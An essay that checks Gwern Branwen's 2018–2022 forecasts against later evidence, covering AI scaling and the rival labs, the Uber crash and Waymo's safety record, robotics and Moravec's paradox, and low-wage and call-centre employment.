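Branwen dated the essay 28 May 2020, but he must have written this sentence later, because it mentions the limited public access to GPT-3 that OpenAI announced on 11 June. He has since replaced the original commentary in *May 2020 News* (Gwern, 2020) with a pointer to the essay, so that page doesn't help narrow the date. The second half of 2020 fits. Some nearby passages are dated 26 October and December of that year, and by 28 July readers of Slashdot (2020) were already arguing about the sentence's subject, an "AI overhang", the idea that people could already build transformative AI but had not realised it.

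His reasons were that Google Brain was too practical to gamble on scale, that DeepMind meant to rebuild the brain's abilities module by module, which he thought might take another decade or two, and that Meta's lab was "irrelevant and uninterested". In his view, all of them had the money and hardware to copy OpenAI but lacked "the courage of their convictions". He suggested watching whether organisations beyond the usual AI labs joined in. On 26 October he reported that nobody else had trained a dense model with more than 17 billion parameters.

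DeepMind was already close to doing so. It dates its Gopher model to December 2020 in documentation published a year later. In May 2022 Branwen himself wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that DeepMind and Google Brain were prioritizing scaling and that several organisations had built their own GPT-3s. ChatGPT came out that November, and Google merged its two labs the next spring to compete with it.

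Spending since then has been on a different scale from anything in the essay. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had a capital cost of $35 billion. That is more than the whole Manhattan Project, which Branwen put at about $28 billion, adjusted for inflation, when he joked about whether the field could afford a ten-thousandth of it. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* named a SpaceX site in Tennessee as the largest in the world. On research philosophy, *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) calls scaling the foundation of the entire industry and complains that people now find scaling laws almost trivial.

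Branwen's forecast was wrong, though one could defend it by pointing to the word "many". Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers just five of the largest frontier developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these labs used between a third and a half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But an arms race needs only a few rich competitors, and he had written off two of the five.

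His explanation of who would scale models holds up better than his forecast. He thought belief in scaling was scarcer than money, and the history of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, supports this. In January 2021 he listed a group of people who had just left OpenAI, including Dario Amodei, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Tom Henighan. All four had worked on the scaling-laws paper and already believed in scaling when they helped to found Anthropic. He didn't foresee how quickly the sceptics would follow once a product had millions of users.

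### What he revised in 2022

In his May 2022 follow-up, Branwen still held his main thesis, that the scaling curves had not bent. But he promptly revised his view of parameter counts because of Chinchilla, predicting that "Parameter scaling halts" and that PaLM would remain the largest dense model. As far as published sizes show, he was right. He later added notes in brackets on how he thought the other forecasts had turned out.

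Gwern's "most important wrong prediction", as he called it, was that big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to powerful models, and would instead use them behind the scenes for things like ranking search results. Six months later ChatGPT caused what he calls a Sputnik moment, after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into a space race. He doesn't feel bad about the error, because he thinks nobody can predict such moments. That is a fair excuse for missing the date but a weaker one for expecting no race at all, since in 2020 he had asked whether any organisation would treat GPT-3 "as a Sputnik moment" and predicted that none would.

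He also softened his view of mixtures of experts. In 2022 he allowed that they might become useful but doubted the standard design, and in a later note he argues that the successful versions, with many small experts around a dense core, are very different from the earlier ones. He conceded, too, that nobody had yet shown that the largest vision models resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network. Other expectations needed no correction. He thought video would be the next kind of data that deep learning learned to generate well, and OpenAI showed convincing clips with Sora in February 2024. He suggested mathematics as a possible surprise, two years before AlphaProof's Olympiad results.

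He called China's companies a question mark in 2020 and later wrote that China was "overrated probably". Epoch's report on Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, which has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's, is evidence for this view, but DeepSeek's work on reasoning is evidence against it. He never said who overrated China or by what measure, so the claim is too vague to grade.

### Do forecasters learn?

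Branwen's harshest passage is about other AI researchers, who he said had no coherent model of progress and "do not learn from any falsified predictions". This report doesn't grade that claim because it is a complaint, but surveys by the research group AI Impacts can be used to test it. In 2016 the group asked researchers who had published at leading conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2061. That date was 2060 in the summer 2022 survey and 2047 in the autumn 2023 survey.

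The first interval supports him. GPT-3 was released in the middle of it, yet the date moved by only one year in six. The second interval contradicts the word "any", because the date moved by thirteen years in little more than one, after ChatGPT was released. Some of that shift could come from different people answering, but it is too large to dismiss. Researchers did learn, but more from ChatGPT, which everyone could use, than from the paper that had convinced Branwen.

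AI experts may still be underestimating progress. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* scored 18 months of forecasts and found that the experts had expected slower progress than occurred. They did better than the general public and the superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd counted $100 billion by July. Todd himself was more bullish than most, but he predicted a best score of only 32% by the end of the year on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and models reached 94% by September.

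## Was he right about self-driving cars, robots and manual work?

Branwen was optimistic about AI, but not about self-driving cars. In *2018 News* he called them the year's biggest disappointment "by far", for two reasons. One of Uber's test cars had killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, that March. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, had promised a full public service but barely launched one.

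### The Uber crash

Gwern blamed Uber's management rather than the technology. By his account, the company put a car it knew to be erratic on the road, switched off its emergency braking, halved the number of safety drivers and gave them no alerts. He said the software detected the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, long in advance and would have braked if Uber had allowed it. His source was the preliminary report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. According to Fortune's (2018) account of that report, the system determined that emergency braking was needed 1.3 seconds before impact but could not alert the operator.

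The agency's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), confirms much of this. Uber had disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking whenever its own system was driving. About five months before the crash, it had also cut the crew from two people to one.

But Uber's software did not predict the accident in the way Branwen thought. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as stationary or as traffic in the next lane. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop the car within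 Uber's limits on braking. It then waited one second, as designed, in case of a false alarm, and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

The Volvo's own automatic braking might well have saved her. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with that system switched on and its sensors working perfectly. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Branwen was therefore right that disabling the system mattered, but he overestimated Uber's software.

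He also left out the operator, whose inattention the NTSB named as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the driving time looking down. Tempe police had made the streaming public in June 2018, six months before the review. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB also faulted Uber for rarely checking on its operators and for ignoring how badly people monitor a machine that seldom fails. This doesn't weaken Branwen's broader point that we can learn little about the best self-driving cars from a badly run test programme.

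### Waymo after the "paper launch"

In 2018 Waymo hoped to start a ride-hailing service in Phoenix by the end of the year, as Automotive Fleet reported. It launched in December, but only for a few hundred people who had already been testing the cars, and with safety drivers at the wheel. Gwern called this a "paper launch", which was fair. He wondered whether the Uber crash had made Waymo reconsider how safe its own cars were, and concluded: "As Waymo goes, so the sector goes." In *2019 News* he complained that there had been little meaningful news and called self-driving cars "a bitter mystery".

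The most likely explanation is reliability. Waymo estimates that human drivers have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles on the kinds of streets where it operates. A program that gets 99% of its split-second judgements right can be impressive in a demonstration, but it would cause deadly crashes on the road. Branwen's one-second rule described what networks could usually do, whereas safe driving depends on handling the rare cases too.

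Waymo opened fully driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in October 2020. Growth was slow at first and then very fast. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* gives 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, and suggests that the company could reach a million by early 2026. In November 2026 it was still providing only a little over half a million (Sataua 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The service now covers 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

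September was Waymo's busiest month yet in California, with 1.53 million rides, but its cars carried no passenger for nearly half of their miles (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo also still accounts for only about one in every 16,000 miles driven by Americans. Its cars cover roughly 200 million miles a year, while Americans drive more than three trillion.

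### How safe the cars are

The most favourable figures come from Waymo itself, which compares its crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles in five cities, up to June 2026, with estimates for human drivers. It counts its own crashes from reports that federal rules require. It bases the human estimates on police records, adjusted for the streets its cars use most and for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

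In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, published a separate check. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the narrative of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They then compared the rate of such crashes with the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers in the same areas and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the underlying rates.

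| | Waymo's analysis | Insurance institute's study |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Crashes counted | Any with a reported injury | Any worth reporting to the police |
| Waymo, per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Human drivers, per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Difference | 82% lower | 68% lower |

Without Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Its claim of 95% fewer serious-injury crashes is based on much less evidence, about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

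Waymo's results in San Francisco depend heavily on the measure used. Waymo's analysis finds its largest reduction in injury crashes there, 90%. The institute found only a 35% reduction there, against 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). The two studies count different crashes over different periods, so both can be right. The institute also had to rely on Waymo for some of its mileage data. According to a Chinese summary of its study, 凤凰网's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with limits below 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's cars also sometimes drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure in a crash.

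Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so neither percentage reflects the freeway incidents of November 2026. On 5 November three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. It told Sataua that the recent incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

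By the end of the month, Waymo had issued two recalls that covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One was for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. In both cases Waymo's software misinterpreted an unusual scene, as Uber's did in 2018, though the results were far milder for Waymo. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software keeps changing, so past miles are an imperfect guide to how the current cars will perform, and that remote staff still help when a car has trouble.

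### Did the sector follow Waymo?

General Motors put more than $10 billion into Cruise, for years Waymo's closest American rival. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, while Waymo was expanding faster than ever. Ford and Volkswagen had closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022, and Uber had sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

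Other companies followed Waymo onto the road. Amazon's Zoox opened to riders in Las Vegas in September 2025 with a vehicle that has no steering wheel. Baidu, the largest Chinese operator, reached 250,000 driverless rides a week by the end of October 2025, only half a year after Waymo, in a market where Waymo does not operate. In April 2026 California opened its permits to heavy driverless trucks, which was the most significant update to the state's rules since 2018, according to a California State Assembly (2026) briefing.

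Gwern's maxim, "As Waymo goes, so the sector goes", is therefore partly right. Waymo's success showed that a driverless taxi service could work, but it didn't save Cruise, and Baidu might have launched one without it. If Waymo had given up in 2019, that would have been a harder test of the maxim.

He also wrote that the sector's future was "in considerably more doubt" than that of factory robots. This is too vague to grade, since doubt is compatible with any outcome. But the comparison looks weaker now, because driverless cars carry paying passengers in cities every day, while most robots that learn their skills are still in trials.

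In 2019 he also congratulated Elon Musk and Tesla on snatching victory at the last moment. He was judging the year, probably Tesla's finances, so the remark gets no grade. It would have been premature as praise for Tesla's self-driving technology. Musk promised that April that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. 凤凰网 reports that by late July 2026 the company had driven about 380,000 miles without a human driver, roughly one seven-hundredth of Waymo's total.

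### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 Moravec gave an evolutionary explanation of why reasoning is easier for computers than seeing and moving. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to perfect seeing and moving, so these feel effortless even though they take enormous computation. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and people find it hard because they are not very good at it.

Branwen wrote in 2018 that the rise of deep learning "has been the fall of Moravec's paradox". He observed that nobody was surprised any longer when a computer mastered Go, while photorealistic faces, lifelike voices and Waymo's cars astonished people. He was right about perception, since phones now routinely recognize faces and transcribe speech, but less so about movement.

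Both of his reviews list OpenAI's work on a robot hand. In 2019 the hand solved a Rubik's cube, but it succeeded only 60% of the time on simpler scrambles needing 15 rotations and 20% of the time on the hardest, which needed 26. By 2021 OpenAI had closed its robotics team, and co-founder Wojciech Zaremba explained that progress was faster where data was plentiful. Language models could learn from existing text, but someone has to record a robot's experience hour by hour.

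Later robots have gained some of that knowledge from pretrained models. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence tested one, π0.5, on tidying kitchens and bedrooms it had never seen. Its training data included only about 400 hours of mobile robots doing housework, recorded in around 100 homes, along with data from other robots and the web. The robot often completed the chores but still made mistakes that a child would not.

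Commercial machines were more limited. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid for the home. When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried it, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled every chore she saw, and putting three items in a dishwasher took five minutes. Factories are easier because the task and the surroundings stay the same. Figure, another maker of humanoids, put its robots to useful work at a BMW plant in South Carolina, but only on one task, loading sheet-metal parts. It reported in November 2025 that they had loaded more than 90,000 parts over 11 months.

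Branwen's claim is partly right. Driving is the best evidence for it, and also suggests why manual work is harder. A self-driving car has to perceive a great deal, but it only has to steer, accelerate and brake, and it has to avoid touching anything. A robot that folds laundry has to handle soft objects that change shape as it grips them. Meanwhile, AI has solved open problems in mathematics, so the gap Moravec described between reasoning and dexterity has, if anything, widened.

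The robots also count somewhat against Branwen's remark that hardware would stay expensive "even if software is solved". Many employers could afford NEO, whose price is about sixteen months of full-time pay at the federal minimum wage, but in 2025 its software was not good enough to do the work.

### Manual jobs

Branwen expected "a lot of blue-collar jobs for a long time to come", but "increasingly crummy" ones. He has been right so far about the number of jobs. Between 2018 and 2025, American construction employment rose from about 7.3 million to 8.3 million, and manufacturing employment stayed near 12.7 million. A cheap, competent robot could still reduce those numbers.

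The second half is wrong, at least about pay. The economists David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew found in *The Unexpected Compression* (2023) that pay for low-wage Americans rose fast enough after the pandemic to reverse roughly a third of the growth in wage inequality since 1980. Employers were short of workers, and young people without degrees could leave bad jobs for better-paid ones. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that favours labour, estimated that low-wage workers' real pay rose 15.3% between 2019 and 2024. But by the middle of 2025, pay was growing more slowly for the lowest-paid quarter of workers than for the highest-paid.

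Gwern did not define "crummy", and his forecast could be defended on the grounds that a job can get worse while its pay improves, through closer surveillance or less predictable hours. Pay is the aspect with the best data. Low-paid workers are not all blue-collar, or the reverse, though Gwern himself had the minimum wage in mind. Pay rose because of a labour shortage, not because of progress in robotics or the lack of it, so the rise is evidence against his forecast but not much evidence about automation.

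AI's first clear effects on employment have appeared in desk work. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in American payroll records that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, relative to less exposed ones. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in October 2026 that global call-centre employment was 5.3% below its peak of December 2023, after more than a decade of growth. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the call-centre workers who moved on found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. The Philippine industry association, though, says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025. Moving to a worse-paid job after a machine learns to do the old one is close to what Branwen predicted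 for manual workers, but it has happened to call-centre staff first.
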